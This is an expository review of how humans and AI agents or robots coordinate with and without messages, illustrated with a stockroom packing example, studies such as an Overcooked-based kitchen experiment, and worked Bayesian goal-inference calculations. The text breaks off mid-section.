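# Implicit and explicit coordination between humans and AI agents, and how agents detect breakdowns in collaboration

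## What implicit and explicit coordination are

Coordination means managing how teammates' actions depend on one another. One worker may need what another has just finished, two may need the same tool at once, or two may be free to do a job that needs doing only once. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee review written with military teams in mind, adopts the definition "managing dependencies between activities" and applies it to teams of people and AI systems.

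Team researchers divide coordination into two kinds. In explicit coordination, teammates send messages meant to coordinate their work, such as plans, requests, questions and confirmations. In implicit coordination, they watch one another, anticipate what comes next and fit their own actions to it. Researchers have studied explicit coordination since the 1950s, according to *Coordination Processes in Work Teams* (Rico, Sánchez-Manzanares and colleagues, 2011). Research on implicit coordination is more recent. *Teamwork in Acute Care Teams* (Zimmermann, 2022) reviews 31 studies of it, the earliest from 1990. Many of them deal with crews who act under pressure, such as pilots, anaesthetists, firefighters and naval officers.

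Suppose a person and a robot have two orders to pack in a stockroom, A and B. They could divide the work by talking. The person offers to do A and asks the robot to do B, and the robot confirms. They could also divide it without talking. The person takes an item that belongs to A off a shelf, and the robot estimates from its camera images that the person has taken A, so it starts on B. Roboticists call such an estimate goal inference.

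If all goes well, both versions end the same way, and the silent one is quicker. In the first, the two parties agree on who packs which order, whereas in the second the robot relies on an estimate of what the person is doing, which the person may know nothing about. That estimate can be wrong, for instance because the item on that shelf appears in both orders. The robot's plan then lists the person as packing A, so the robot packs B while the person is packing B as well.

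### One message, several definitions

The distinction between explicit and implicit coordination is less clear than the stockroom example suggests. Suppose that halfway through the job, the person is about to need tape, and the robot says, without being asked, that the last roll is on the bench behind them. This could be classed as either kind of coordination.

By the account in Entin and Serfaty's *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), the robot's announcement would be implicit coordination, because nobody requested it. They trained teams to cope with stress by using what members knew of one another's tasks, so that one member could meet another's need before anyone voiced it. On this view, coordination is explicit when members request what they need. An earlier paper by Serfaty, Entin and Johnston, which Zimmermann quotes, treats information given "in the absence of requests for that information"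 as a sign of implicit coordination.

Another test is whether anyone communicated at all. In 2004, MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty described implicit coordination as the ability to act in concert "without the need for overt communication". The announcement about tape is overt communication, so by that wording it is explicit. Entin and Serfaty also appear in the previous paragraph, which suggests that the field has used the term loosely. *Team implicit coordination based on transactive memory systems* applies the strictest version of this test. It rules out any "linguistic or behavioral communication", so coordination that involved even a nod would not count as implicit. Its example is a basketball player who passes to a teammate without looking.

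Espinosa and colleagues, also in 2004, defined implicit coordination by intention instead. Teams coordinate implicitly when they do so "without consciously trying to coordinate", through knowledge they already share. By this definition, a colleague who mentions the tape on purpose, to save the other a search, is not coordinating implicitly, but one who mutters about it while reaching for something else might be. The definition is hard to apply to robots because nobody has settled what it would take for software to try consciously.

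Many later studies adopted the definition that Rico, Sánchez-Manzanares, Gil and Gibson gave in *Team Implicit Coordination Processes* (2008). Team members coordinate implicitly when they anticipate their colleagues' actions and needs and the demands of the task, and adjust their own behaviour as they go, "without having to communicate directly with each other or plan the activity". The tape announcement seems to fall outside this definition, although when Rico and colleagues listed the behaviours that characterise implicit coordination three years later, the first was giving teammates relevant information without a previous request. An example in their article fits the definition better. A firefighter sees that hose couplings will catch on the stair rail, works out how much hose the colleagues nearest the fire will need, and places the couplings where they cannot snag, without anyone discussing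 it.

This confusion over definitions makes the evidence harder to interpret. Of the 31 studies that Zimmermann reviewed, 15 took their definition from Entin, Serfaty and their co-authors and 14 from Rico's group, with some citing both. At least one study that used Rico's definition measured implicit coordination with a questionnaire item about giving information unasked. A finding that "implicit coordination" helped a team may therefore be about well-timed messages, and be of little use to a designer deciding whether a robot should keep quiet.

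For a person working with a machine, whether a message was sent seems the more useful question, because a message can be acknowledged, queried or misheard and an inference cannot. From here on, implicit coordination means coordinating by observing and anticipating teammates, without messages. The tape announcement is explicit coordination, and messages of this kind are called "volunteered information". A message need not use words. Zimmermann warns against equating speech with explicit coordination and gesture with implicit coordination, and a person who points at order A to claim it has sent a message.

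### The anticipation ratio

Researchers who count volunteered information as implicit coordination have a convenient measure for it, the anticipation ratio. In one common form it divides a team's total communications by its requests:

anticipation ratio = all communications ÷ requests

Suppose the person and the robot exchange 24 messages in a shift, and 6 of them are requests. The ratio of messages to requests is 24 ÷ 6 = 4. A month later they still exchange 24 messages in a shift, but only 3 are requests, because each now tends to supply what the other needs before being asked. The ratio has doubled to 8.

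Other studies divide only the transfers of information or action by the number of requests. If every message that is not a request counts as a transfer, the same two shifts score 18 ÷ 6 = 3 and 21 ÷ 3 = 7. A team that answers every request once and volunteers nothing scores 2 on the first version and 1 on the second, so a ratio above 1 is a sign of anticipation only on the second.

Training can raise the anticipation ratio. Entin and Serfaty taught naval teams to anticipate one another's need for information, and some of the teams also learned to give periodic updates on the situation. Zimmermann reports that in the high-stress scenarios, anticipation ratios rose after training while the rate of communication stayed roughly the same, so the teams asked for less of the information they received. In another study in the review, of 14 control-room crews at a nuclear power plant, the ratio agreed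 well with supervisors' ratings of performance but was unrelated to how long the crews had worked together, which does not fit well with the idea that anticipation grows with familiarity.

The measure also has an obvious weakness, because a robot that reads out every item it scans will raise the ratio without helping anyone. If the team works in silence, there are no requests to divide by, so the ratio cannot measure implicit coordination in the narrower sense at all.

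For that, researchers have to measure movement. Nguyen, Woolley and Gonzalez (2025), in *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams*, put 34 teams of four through an online search-and-rescue game with no communication. Two medics and two engineers could see icons for one another's positions but only a small patch of the map around themselves. Some victims needed an engineer to clear rubble before a medic could reach them, and others needed both roles beside them at once. One of the scores that the researchers computed from the movements, for specialisation, is

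specialisation = *E* × (1 − *O*)

Here *O* is the overlap between the roles, the number of map squares that both visited divided by the number that either visited. *E* compares the entropies of the two roles' movements. It equals 1 when they spread their visits equally widely over the map and falls as one role roams more than the other. If medics and engineers each cover 40 squares and share 10 of them, *O* is 10 ÷ 70, or about 0.14. If their visits are also equally spread, *E* is 1 and the score is 0.86.

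Teams with higher specialisation scores earned more points. This is evidence that silent teams can divide ground well and benefit from it, but a high score can result from luck as well as anticipation. Two pairs who ignored each other and happened to head for opposite corners would get an equally high specialisation score.

### What teammates have to share

Anticipation depends on what is usually called a shared mental model, which is a compatible understanding among teammates of the task, the situation and each other. Rico and colleagues divide this model into a stable part and a changing part. The stable part covers roles and usual methods. In the stockroom, it includes the knowledge that heavy items go in first and that the person handles glass. The changing part, which they call a team situation model, covers the current situation, such as A being half full and the tape nearly gone. A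 robot may know the roles and methods very well while its information about the current situation is minutes out of date.

For a long time, researchers repeated the claim that shared mental models produce implicit coordination more often than they tested it. Hoeft (2006) called it an "oft-noted hypothesis" and set up an experiment with sixty two-person teams to test it. The results in Zimmermann's review are mixed. In a business simulation with 32 student teams, those whose members had more similar mental models also reported more implicit coordination. In a helicopter simulation, teams that planned better understood each other's information needs better, but teams with better understanding did not communicate more efficiently once the workload rose. The second result perhaps deserves more weight because it is based on observed behaviour, while the first is based on questionnaires.

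Common ground is a closely related concept from the study of conversation. It is what the participants know or assume together and can rely on when they act. This requires more than matching models. The person and the robot's software may both have the information that order A ships at noon, so their models match to that extent. But unless the person also knows that the robot has the noon deadline, the person cannot count on it when deciding whether to step away for ten minutes. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, sort common ground by its source: what the parties bring with them, what has happened publicly since they started, and what the present scene makes plain to both, such as a half-filled box on the bench. They also point out that people can wrongly believe they interpret a scene the same way.

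Klein and colleagues describe common ground as a process of testing and repairing mutual understanding. It is clearer to call this process grounding, which includes acknowledgements and clarifying questions. They borrow from the psychologist Herbert Clark a sequence of four steps in which the recipient of a message must attend to it, perceive what it contains, understand it and act on it. Evidence that one step has succeeded is also evidence that the earlier steps have, but not that the later ones have. If the person asks the robot to take order B and it starts picking the items for B, the robot has evidently received and understood the request. A beep that confirms receipt gives the person no reason to think that the robot has matched "B" to the right order.

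Successful grounding through explicit coordination lets a group coordinate implicitly later, with less talk. Zimmermann followed 35 groups of three medical students who had to defibrillate simulated patients repeatedly. Over time, the groups used fewer words, their messages became harder for an outsider to interpret, and they carried out a growing share of the subtasks without speaking.

All this creates mutual predictability, which is the ability of each party to foresee with reasonable accuracy what the others will do. Klein and colleagues also treat it as a duty to act in ways the others can foresee. When everyone follows a known routine, even inaction is informative. If the robot always fetches tape when a box is full and has not gone for any, the person can conclude that B is unfinished. A robot that changed its picking order every few minutes to shorten its route might pack faster alone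 but be a worse partner, because the person would find it harder to predict.

### The basic compact

Klein and colleagues argue that joint work depends on a "basic compact", a commitment by all parties to support the process of coordination. This compact is usually tacit and needs constant renewal. The parties accept that they may have to set aside some of their own short-term goals. They also agree to acknowledge signals, stay reasonably predictable, look for and repair losses of common ground, and tell the others if they intend to drop out.

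Their example is a convoy of two cars. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who does. If Alice has agreed to this, she drives more slowly than she would alone and avoids the clever shortcut. If she has only heard from a third person that Bob might follow, he may easily see her take a string of side streets, decide that she is lost and turn off, leaving her to circle back to look for him. Both drive well, but neither has directly assured the other that they are in a convoy and that they will not leave it without a signal.

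To enter such a compact, a robot needs behaviour that somebody has to build. The stockroom robot would have to confirm an assignment, report a jammed gripper that will keep it from finishing B, and check if it sees signs that the person is not packing A. It would do some of this even when it slowed its own packing.

### Breakdowns, errors and disagreements

A breakdown is a state in which teammates' assumptions differ enough to spoil the actions that depend on them. If the person puts the wrong mug in order A while both parties have the division of labour right, that is an individual error rather than a breakdown, and checking the box against the packing list will catch it. Some differences in assumptions are also harmless. The robot's schedule may have order A leaving at three while the person thinks it leaves at four, but this makes no difference if both orders are ready by two. Klein and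 colleagues go further and hold that differing points of view can improve a team's work, because the members have to reconcile them.

The type of breakdown they found repeatedly begins when one party is wrong about what another knows. In one case, Gary could not travel to Vienna, so his colleague Dave was to repeat a presentation Gary had given in Scotland. Gary asked a production associate, Veronica, to pass the presentation on to Dave. She sent the slides, but Gary had also meant the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate file. Dave did not know the handouts existed, so he never asked for them, and his not asking led Gary to keep assuming he had them. Gary discovered the problem only because he stopped by the day before the trip and found Dave still hurrying to fill the gaps.

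Klein and colleagues argue that this is "more than the lack of a shared understanding". A false belief about what the other party knows affects how someone interprets everything that follows, and they explain away the first signs of a problem. The same can happen in the stockroom. The robot's plan assigns the person to A. The person, who is packing B, sees the robot working and assumes it is packing A. Neither asks, and both treat the silence as confirmation until they reach for the last item on B's list while A's box is still empty.

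## When a team can rely on observation instead of talk

When the person and the robot both packed order B, each took the other's silence for agreement. Silence would usually do no harm, and asking before every box would slow them both down. Whether they can skip asking depends on what each can learn by looking and on what happens if one of them makes a mistake.

### Four conditions

Suppose the robot has to choose an order without asking. First, it needs to see an action that reveals the person's choice, such as writing order A's address on a box. Reaching for a mug doesn't reveal the choice if both orders include one. The robot then has to predict what the person will do next, and the person has to be able to predict the robot, or they may both change course at once. Prediction also depends on agreement about goals and roles. If the robot plans for both orders to leave at noon, but the person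 has decided that B can wait until tomorrow, the robot may interpret every movement correctly and still do the wrong job. Some inferences will still be wrong, so someone must be able to catch a mistake before it does much harm.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the robot sees the telling action clearly 95% of the time, predicts correctly from it 90% of the time, and has an up-to-date record of goals and roles 95% of the time. If these are independent, all three hold in about 81% of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95), so nearly one job in five could start with a clash. That error rate may be tolerable if both boxes stand open on the bench and somebody notices after two items, but it is far too high if the robot seals each box and loads it onto a van.

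The evidence for the four conditions is uneven. Prediction has the firmest support, because experimenters have compared teams trained to anticipate one another with untrained teams. The evidence for visibility comes mainly from comparing separate experiments, and the evidence for agreed roles is largely correlational. The support for the condition about catching mistakes is theoretical, because the experimenters did not vary how serious the consequences of a mistake were.

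The closest evidence on that last condition comes from Zimmermann's observations of medical students defibrillating simulated patients. The students talked more during subtasks that needed several members' attention at once than during subtasks that one member could do alongside other work. They may have done so because tightly linked work leaves little time to notice a wrong guess, but the study did not test that explanation.

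### Learning to predict a teammate

In Entin and Serfaty's experiment, 59 officers and one civilian worked in naval teams to determine whether approaching craft were friendly or hostile. Some teams were trained to anticipate their teammates' need for information, and some of these also learned to give periodic updates. According to Zimmermann's summary, both kinds of trained team anticipated more than a control group that only practised. But total communication fell only in the low-stress scenarios. Under high stress, the teams that gave updates communicated more with colleagues at their own level.

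Under time pressure, the trained teams talked roughly as much as before, so this experiment is weak support for silence in those conditions. The effect of the pressure itself is also unclear. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, a thesis on the same training programme, reports no conclusive effect of stress on the teams' performance.

Other studies in Zimmermann's review found mixed results on how pressure affects coordination. Pairs who built structures from blocks offered each other more unrequested information as time grew short. Airline crews coordinated more implicitly in demanding phases of a flight, but the difference disappeared when the researchers analysed each crew's proportions of implicit and explicit coordination. Anaesthesia teams showed no increase in implicit coordination. Being busy gives a team a reason to talk less but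 does not make its members easier to predict.

Routine seems to help teams coordinate implicitly. Anaesthesia teams and airline crews did so more in the more standardised phases of their work. In a study of 71 amateur doubles pairs in tennis, those with more coaching and more experience together adjusted their positions to each other better, and the players' shared expectations accounted for this link. Nine teams of trainee anaesthetists also coordinated more implicitly as they gained experience together, but only in the routine parts of their simulated operations. When complications arose, how much they coordinated implicitly did not change significantly with experience.

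New teams can be dangerous. Zimmermann cites a finding that 44% of aviation accidents happened on a newly formed crew's first flight and 73% on its first day. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of all flights have new crews, because if airlines reshuffle crews often, many safe flights will have new crews too.

In the stockroom, this would favour a robot that works in a regular order and a person who has seen it do so many times. A new robot has no such history with the person, even if its software has packed many boxes elsewhere.

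### When teammates cannot see each other

One experiment in Zimmermann's review shows how much teams need messages when they can see little. Thirteen teams of four collected coloured blocks from nine rooms in a computer simulation and carried them to a drop zone. Players could see only the blocks in their current room and could not see their teammates' positions, although the colour of a door showed whether someone was in an adjacent room. They sat in silence behind boards and communicated by choosing messages from menus.

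The experimenters varied the complexity of the task. In the simplest version, a team had to deliver six blue blocks. In a harder version, the team had to deliver 16 blocks in two alternating colour sequences, with one colour assigned to each player. In the most complex version, the team had to deliver six blocks of five colours in a fixed order, with nobody assigned to any colour. The average time per block rose from 15.3 seconds in the simplest task to 20.7 and then 26.3 seconds, and messages per block rose from 1.4 to 2.4 and then 3.4. How much players depended on what others were doing seems to have mattered more than the number of blocks.

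The experimenters then compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest. They divided volunteered information into goal messages, which concerned the next blocks in the sequence, and status updates, which did not. "I have a yellow block" is a goal message if the team still needs yellow, and "I am in Room A1" is a status update. In the most complex task, the fastest teams sent goal messages at a higher rate than the slowest did (*p* = .039). In the simplest task, the slowest teams sent more status updates than the fastest did.

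In both of the harder tasks, the fastest teams volunteered information at a higher rate than the slowest teams. The experimenters used Entin and Serfaty's definition and counted these unrequested messages as implicit coordination. If a player picked up a yellow block and said nothing, a teammate could easily fetch another one and discover the duplication only on reaching the drop zone. The goal message gave teammates information they could not see, in time for them to choose a different block. The experiment therefore shows the value of volunteered information, but provides little evidence about coordinating in silence.

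Even that result is tentative. Its *p*-value of .039 is below the usual threshold of .05 but above the stricter .017 that the experimenters had adopted to allow for multiple comparisons. The comparison also leaves out the three teams in the middle. And a team that finds blocks quickly has more finds to announce, so some of the goal messages may have been a result of speed rather than a cause of it.

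Still, the distinction between goals and status is useful in a stockroom. If a rack hides the robot from the person, the robot can help the person plan by stating its goal, such as "I'm taking order B." A status message like "I'm at shelf four" is less helpful because the person has to work out why the robot is there, and half the items on that shelf may belong to either order.

In the search-and-rescue game that Nguyen and colleagues used, by contrast, players could not send messages but could see every teammate's position. Specialisation, meaning a clean division of the map between medics and engineers, correlated with team performance at .38. When the researchers grouped the teams by specialisation, the lowest group averaged 233 points, the middle group 500 and the highest 506, so most of the gain came from avoiding a bad division. The best teams also pulled ahead in specialisation early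 and stayed ahead throughout.

Players can evidently coordinate silently when they see where everyone is. Nguyen and colleagues had no group that could talk, so it is unknown how well this works compared with talking. The block and rescue games also differ in too many ways to credit visibility alone.

### When the task changes

The rescue game also changed partway through. For the first three minutes, teams could save badly injured victims, who were worth the most points and needed a medic and an engineer beside them at once. After that, only the other victims remained, and it paid to spread out. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each team changed its spacing:

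spacing change = |*D*₂ − *D*₁| ÷ max(*D*₁, *D*₂)

*D*₁ is the average distance between medics and engineers before the three-minute mark, and *D*₂ is the average distance after it. If *D*₁ is 12 squares and *D*₂ is 18, the change is 6 ÷ 18, or 0.33. Teams with a medium amount of change averaged 567 points, compared with 378 for teams that changed little and 294 for teams that changed a lot. The estimated best value was about 0.35, but the evidence that scores peaked at a medium amount of change was marginal.

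The formula doesn't account for direction, so a team that bunched together when it should have spread out could get the same score as one that did the reverse. The researchers' analysis over time helps distinguish the two. They report that the best teams kept medics and engineers close while the badly injured victims were available, then moved them apart. The teams did this without talking, but all the players had read the rules in advance and could anticipate the change.

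Unplanned changes are harder to handle. In *Building team effectiveness through adaptation*, Rico, Gibson and colleagues (2019) theorise that a change in the task may leave the team's shared mental model out of line with the situation, depending on who is in the team, how it is organised and what state it is in. If the model no longer fits, the team has to change its balance of implicit and explicit coordination.

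Suppose a customer adds six wine glasses to order B while the robot is packing it. The usual rule is that the person handles glass, but the person could follow it either by taking over the whole order or by packing only the glasses and handing the box back. Each party could confidently predict what the other will do and be wrong. Watching more closely would not help much, because the person may not have decided yet, whereas asking one question would settle it.

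Rico and colleagues also distinguish between phases of work. They expect teams to do better with more implicit than explicit coordination in action phases, when the team is carrying out its task, and the reverse in transition phases. In the stockroom, the natural transition is the gap between batches of orders, when the two can divide the work aloud before packing in silence. The glasses would force a transition in the middle of a batch.

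The evidence for this theory is indirect. Zimmermann cites studies in which better teams coordinated more explicitly during non-routine events, which is consistent with the theory. The findings on trainee anaesthetists support it less clearly, since their explicit coordination during complications did not rise significantly as they gained experience together.

Some evidence also weighs against relying on familiarity when the task changes. In *Team coordination dynamics*, teams returned for a second session either intact or with new teammates, and the experimenters then introduced unexpected obstacles. The mixed teams had more stable coordination, and greater stability was associated with overcoming more obstacles. Perhaps the intact teams had a routine that was too specific to the first session. David (2026) similarly argues that a team's resilience depends partly on its ability to restructure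 its coordination, for example by letting someone else lead for a while. A robot with a year's record of one person's habits might still assign high confidence to its predictions when the task has changed and the record no longer applies.

### An objection from sport

The field studies collected in *Team Cognition in Sport* (Bourbousson, Feigean and Seiler, 2019) do not fit well with the assumption, made so far, that silent coordination depends on shared knowledge. Sport should be a good place to see that dependence, because experts play together for years and have little time to talk.

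In one study of doubles tennis, winning pairs talked about twice as much as losing pairs, and there was more talk around the points they won. Much of the effective talk was one player asking what the other would do and getting an answer. In a high-level basketball game, most of the knowledge the players used was shared by only a few of them at a time, and it kept changing as they played. Expert rowers improved their coordination by becoming more aware of how the boat was moving, while their direct awareness of one another declined.

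Bourbousson and colleagues conclude that teammates rarely share a full understanding, and that even experts need to talk to keep their understanding up to date. How much does this weaken the case for the four conditions?

The tennis finding is perhaps the least damaging. Doubles partners have time to talk between points, so they could be planning aloud then and playing the rallies mostly in silence, as Rico and colleagues would expect. Winning may also make pairs talk more. The finding that shared expectations helped amateur pairs position themselves is compatible with winning pairs talking a lot between rallies.

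Basketball is a stronger objection to the claim that everyone must share the same model. It suggests that teammates can share much less, covering only the parts of their jobs that affect each other. The stockroom robot therefore needs to know only which order the person has taken and roughly when the person will want the tape, rather than the person's whole plan for the day.

The rowers coordinated through an object that all of them were moving, which suggests that a shared object may be better to watch than a teammate. In the stockroom, the shared objects are the two boxes on the bench. A robot that tracked the contents of each box could tell that A was still empty without estimating the person's intentions. The visibility condition therefore still holds, but "the actions that matter" should include their effects on shared objects.

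### What carries over to AI teammates

Most of the evidence so far concerns people working with people. A person can guess a lot about a human colleague from a shared upbringing, similar training and a similar body, but much less about a machine.

In a simple enough task, observation may be enough. *Examining the Effects of Cognitive Assistive Agents on Team Coordination* (Begerowski, Waldherr and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which two people built three carts from toy parts while an agent sent them kits of parts along a conveyor. In the high-autonomy version, the agent watched their progress, sent the next kit as they finished the current one and told them only afterwards. In early results from seven teams, the four with this agent were faster and made fewer errors than the three with an agent that had only physical capabilities. Seven teams are too few to establish much, and a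 hidden experimenter made the agent's decisions, though a robot arm moved the kits. The task suits coordination without talk because cameras show the build, there are only three kinds of kit, and a kit that arrives early can wait on the conveyor.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a real AI agent in a faster and messier task. Theory of mind is the ability to estimate what others believe, want and intend, and it is mutual when the person and the agent each do this about the other. Participants made burgers with the agent in a simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. The agent combined GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, with fixed rules that let it react quickly.

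The kitchen had the same ambiguity as the stockroom. All three kinds of burger needed bread, and beef and lettuce each went into two of them, so a single action rarely showed which burger a teammate was making. But both players could see everything else, including each other's position, what each was carrying, how far along the cooking was, and the time left on every order. A correct burger added 15 to 25 points, and a wrong or missed one subtracted 10.

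The researchers analysed data from 68 participants in four groups, which differed in who could send messages. Each participant played three games with an agent that had a theory-of-mind module and three with one that did not. The module periodically summarised the person's habits and likely plans, and the agent used the summary to adjust its behaviour. The table gives the average of the participants' best scores with each agent.

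| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Teams scored highest with no messaging and lowest with two-way messaging. Averaged over both agents, the gap was about 15 points, the value of one lettuce burger. Zhang and colleagues report that the messaging conditions had a statistically significant effect, which they attribute to the burden of sending and reading messages while playing. Participants steered with the keyboard but had to use the mouse to send a message. Most sent fewer than one message per game on average.

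Because people sent hardly any messages, writing them cannot have taken up much of their time. The agent's messages are a more likely cause. The agent could send up to ten words at a time, and it considered doing so every 25 steps of a 500-step game, or 20 times, not counting replies. Failures such as missed orders and kitchen fires also support this explanation, since they were more common in the two-way group than in the group where only the person could send messages, by an average of 0.77.

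Still, participants who managed to read the messages said they used them to avoid work the agent had already claimed. Some also noticed that the agent's words and actions did not match, which would make them less inclined to read later messages. A more capable model might remove the mismatch, but the player would still have to look away from the pan to read.

The theory-of-mind module had no significant effect on the score, but it made participants feel better understood, which they judged mainly by whether the agent complemented their work instead of repeating it. In a separate trial with a partner that followed fixed rules, the module had raised the average score from 115.5 to 136. The results may differ because people adapt to whichever agent they get and can make up for a missing module, while a partner with fixed rules cannot.

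The kitchen in this study came close to meeting all four conditions, so the results don't show that AI teammates should keep quiet in general. Almost everything was visible, a displayed list of orders gave both players the same goal, and the penalty for a wrong burger was smaller than the reward for a right one. The players had not divided the roles in advance, but they could see each other's choices quickly enough to adjust.

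*Let's Think Together!* describes an experiment with a different result. Teams of three worked in NeoCITIES, an emergency-response simulation where they had to allocate scarce resources within a set time. Some teams had one AI member, some had two and some were all human. Communication helped both human-AI and all-human teams build a shared understanding faster, but communicating about actions and sharing goals explicitly particularly helped the teams with AI members. People in these teams also trusted their AI teammates less and felt that the team shared less understanding, and the similarity of their mental models was inconsistent.

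The results of the two experiments may differ because of how much players can learn by watching each other. In a kitchen, a player who carries lettuce to the chopping board shows part of the plan. When a team allocates scarce resources, players may most need to know which emergency a teammate means to serve next, and they can't see that until the resource has gone. The NeoCITIES result also resembles the finding about goal messages in the block experiment, where players saw little of each other. Neither study varied visibility, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, though a fairly easy one to test.

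Open-ended answers in Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire also suggest how people learn to predict a machine. Some participants looked at whether the agent always did its tasks in the same order. Others looked for a division of labour, such as the agent cooking beef because the participant was chopping lettuce. A packing robot could support both habits by working in a consistent order and leaving alone any job the person has visibly begun.

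### A checklist for the stockroom

The person and the robot need to shift from talk to observation separately for each kind of job. They might pack ordinary orders in silence for weeks and still talk through every order that contains glass. The robot's designers could have it run through these checks before it acts on an inference alone.

| Check | The robot can go by observation | The robot should speak first |
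|---|---|---|
| Can each party see what matters? | Both boxes are open on the bench, and the person has put in an item found only in A. | A rack hides one box, or the only item taken so far is on both lists. |
| Can each predict the other? | They have packed many similar orders, and the robot keeps to its usual sequence. | The person is new, or a software update has changed the robot's sequence. |
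| Do they agree on goals and roles? | They divided this batch aloud, and both know the noon deadline. | The robot has only assumed that the person will take A. |
| Has the task stayed the same? | The orders are as they were when the batch began. | A customer has added glasses to B, or the deadline has moved. |
| Can they catch a mistake cheaply? | A duplicate would show after an item or two, and either could put it back. | The robot is about to seal the box or use the last of the stock. |

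In the example with two Bs, the robot would have failed the third check before it picked up anything, because its plan assigned A to the person and the person had never agreed to that. Saying "I'll take B if you take A" and waiting for an answer would have been enough.

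## Anticipating a human teammate's next step

If a robot has not asked what order a person is doing the steps in, it has to estimate the order from their movements and use it to predict what they will do next. The arithmetic is simple. Knowing how people act and deciding how far to rely on a prediction that may be wrong are harder.

### From actions to a goal

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) describes how a robot that helps a person cook would usually infer the person's goal. The robot starts with a probability for each goal the person might have. It also needs an action model, which gives the probability that a person with a certain goal would take a certain action. When the person acts, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the goal probabilities. It can then combine them with the action model to predict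 the person's next action.

In the stockroom, the list is "pack A" and "pack B", at 0.5 each. For any action the robot sees, the new belief in A is

*P*(A | action) = *P*(action | A) × *P*(A) ÷ [*P*(action | A) × *P*(A) + *P*(action | B) × *P*(B)]

Suppose the person turns into the left aisle, which holds most of A's items. Someone packing A would do this with probability 0.8, and someone packing B with probability 0.2. The belief in A rises to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10), or 0.8. The person then picks up a mug, which has probability 0.6 under A and 0.3 under B. The belief in A is now 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.06), or about 0.89.

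How much each observation shifts the belief depends only on the ratio of its likelihoods under the two orders. The left turn is four times as likely under A as under B, and the mug is twice as likely, so together they favour A by eight to one, a probability of 8/9. Fetching tape would not change the belief, because both orders need it equally.

To predict the next action, the robot averages over the goals, weighting each by its probability. If the person will reach for tissue paper next with probability 0.7 when packing A and 0.1 when packing B, the overall probability is 0.89 × 0.7 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 0.63. So the robot can be fairly sure which order the person is packing and still quite unsure of their next movement.

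The 0.89 also depends on the list of goals being complete. The person might be restocking the left aisle and not packing anything. If the robot had given restocking a starting probability of 0.1, with 0.45 each for A and B, and both actions had probability 0.9 under restocking, its belief in A would have ended at 0.67 and in restocking at 0.25. Writing the list is itself a research problem. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, a 2026 paper on robot arms that people steer, treats finding the likely goals as a separate problem from choosing among them. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that methods of this kind typically choose from a finite set of goals or from simple symbolic ones. It instead represents a goal as a short program that can include subgoals and their order.

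The starting probabilities also matter. Ghose and colleagues start with all goals equally likely, which ignores what the robot knows about the person's habits. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, point out that without such knowledge, a robot cannot use the time of day to predict an eight o'clock coffee. But a confident starting belief can be worse than equal probabilities if it is wrong. In the example where both parties pack B, the robot might start with a belief in A of 0.95. If the person then takes two actions that favour B by four to one and two to one, the robot's belief in A falls only to 0.70, and it keeps packing B.

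Multiplying the ratios also treats each action as independent evidence. If the person takes three items from one shelf because they are already standing there, the second and third items add little evidence about their goal. Ghose and colleagues therefore let the probability of an action depend on what came before it. They assume that the person keeps the same goal, which fails if a courier arrives early and the person sets A aside to finish something else.

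### Where the action model comes from

The 0.8 and the 0.2 have to come from somewhere. A common choice is to assume that people are roughly rational and tend to choose actions that achieve their goal at low cost. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a standard version:

*P*(action | goal) = exp(−*β* × cost of action) ÷ sum of exp(−*β* × cost) over all available actions

The cost of an action is the estimated cost of the best plan that begins with it, and *β* sets how reliably the person picks the lower-cost option. If packing A takes 20 steps when the person goes left first and 24 when they go right first, the formula gives a left turn a probability of 0.80 at *β* = 0.35 and 0.98 at *β* = 1. At *β* = 0, the person would choose at random, and an observer would learn nothing from the turn.

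People seem to reason in a similar way about one another. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) describes an experiment in which 60 participants watched an agent's action on a set of blocks and judged which of two arrangements it was trying to build. In other trials, they saw the arrangement and judged which action had led to it. A model based on planning matched their judgements closely (*r* = .88). This is good evidence about how people interpret actions in a simple setting, but weaker evidence about how they act, since people may not choose the shortest route. A packer with a sore back, for example, may well take a longer one.

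The formula also assumes that the person can estimate the costs, which a newcomer has to learn from experience. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) models that learning. In its model, people value an option by averaging the outcomes they remember from similar choices, giving more weight to recent ones. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez built the model into an agent and paired it with people in a rescue game, where a medic and a firefighter each chose one of two rooms to search. Some rounds rewarded splitting up and others rewarded going together.

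The predictions did not help. Among the 194 people in the analysis, teams averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the agent predicted the person's choices and 0.65 when it ignored them. A random partner scored 0.54 and an optimal one 0.86. The predictions probably didn't help because the model, with its standard settings, matched at most 65% of people's choices. A coin toss between two rooms would match about half. After the researchers fitted the settings to each person, the match rose to 80%, and the predicting agent did better in the rounds that called for splitting up. That improvement came from simulations that replayed recorded choices, so they could not show how people would respond to a better partner. It still needs to be tested with people.

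#### Learning from play

A robot can also learn from how people have behaved. Much of this research uses *Overcooked*, the game on which Zhang and colleagues' burger kitchen is based. Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) describe how the work developed in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves were rigid. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to imitate recorded human players, then trained an agent with that model as its partner. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues instead used a method called fictitious co-play. They trained an agent with a population of artificial partners, including versions saved before, during and after the partners' training, so that it practised with beginners as well as experts.

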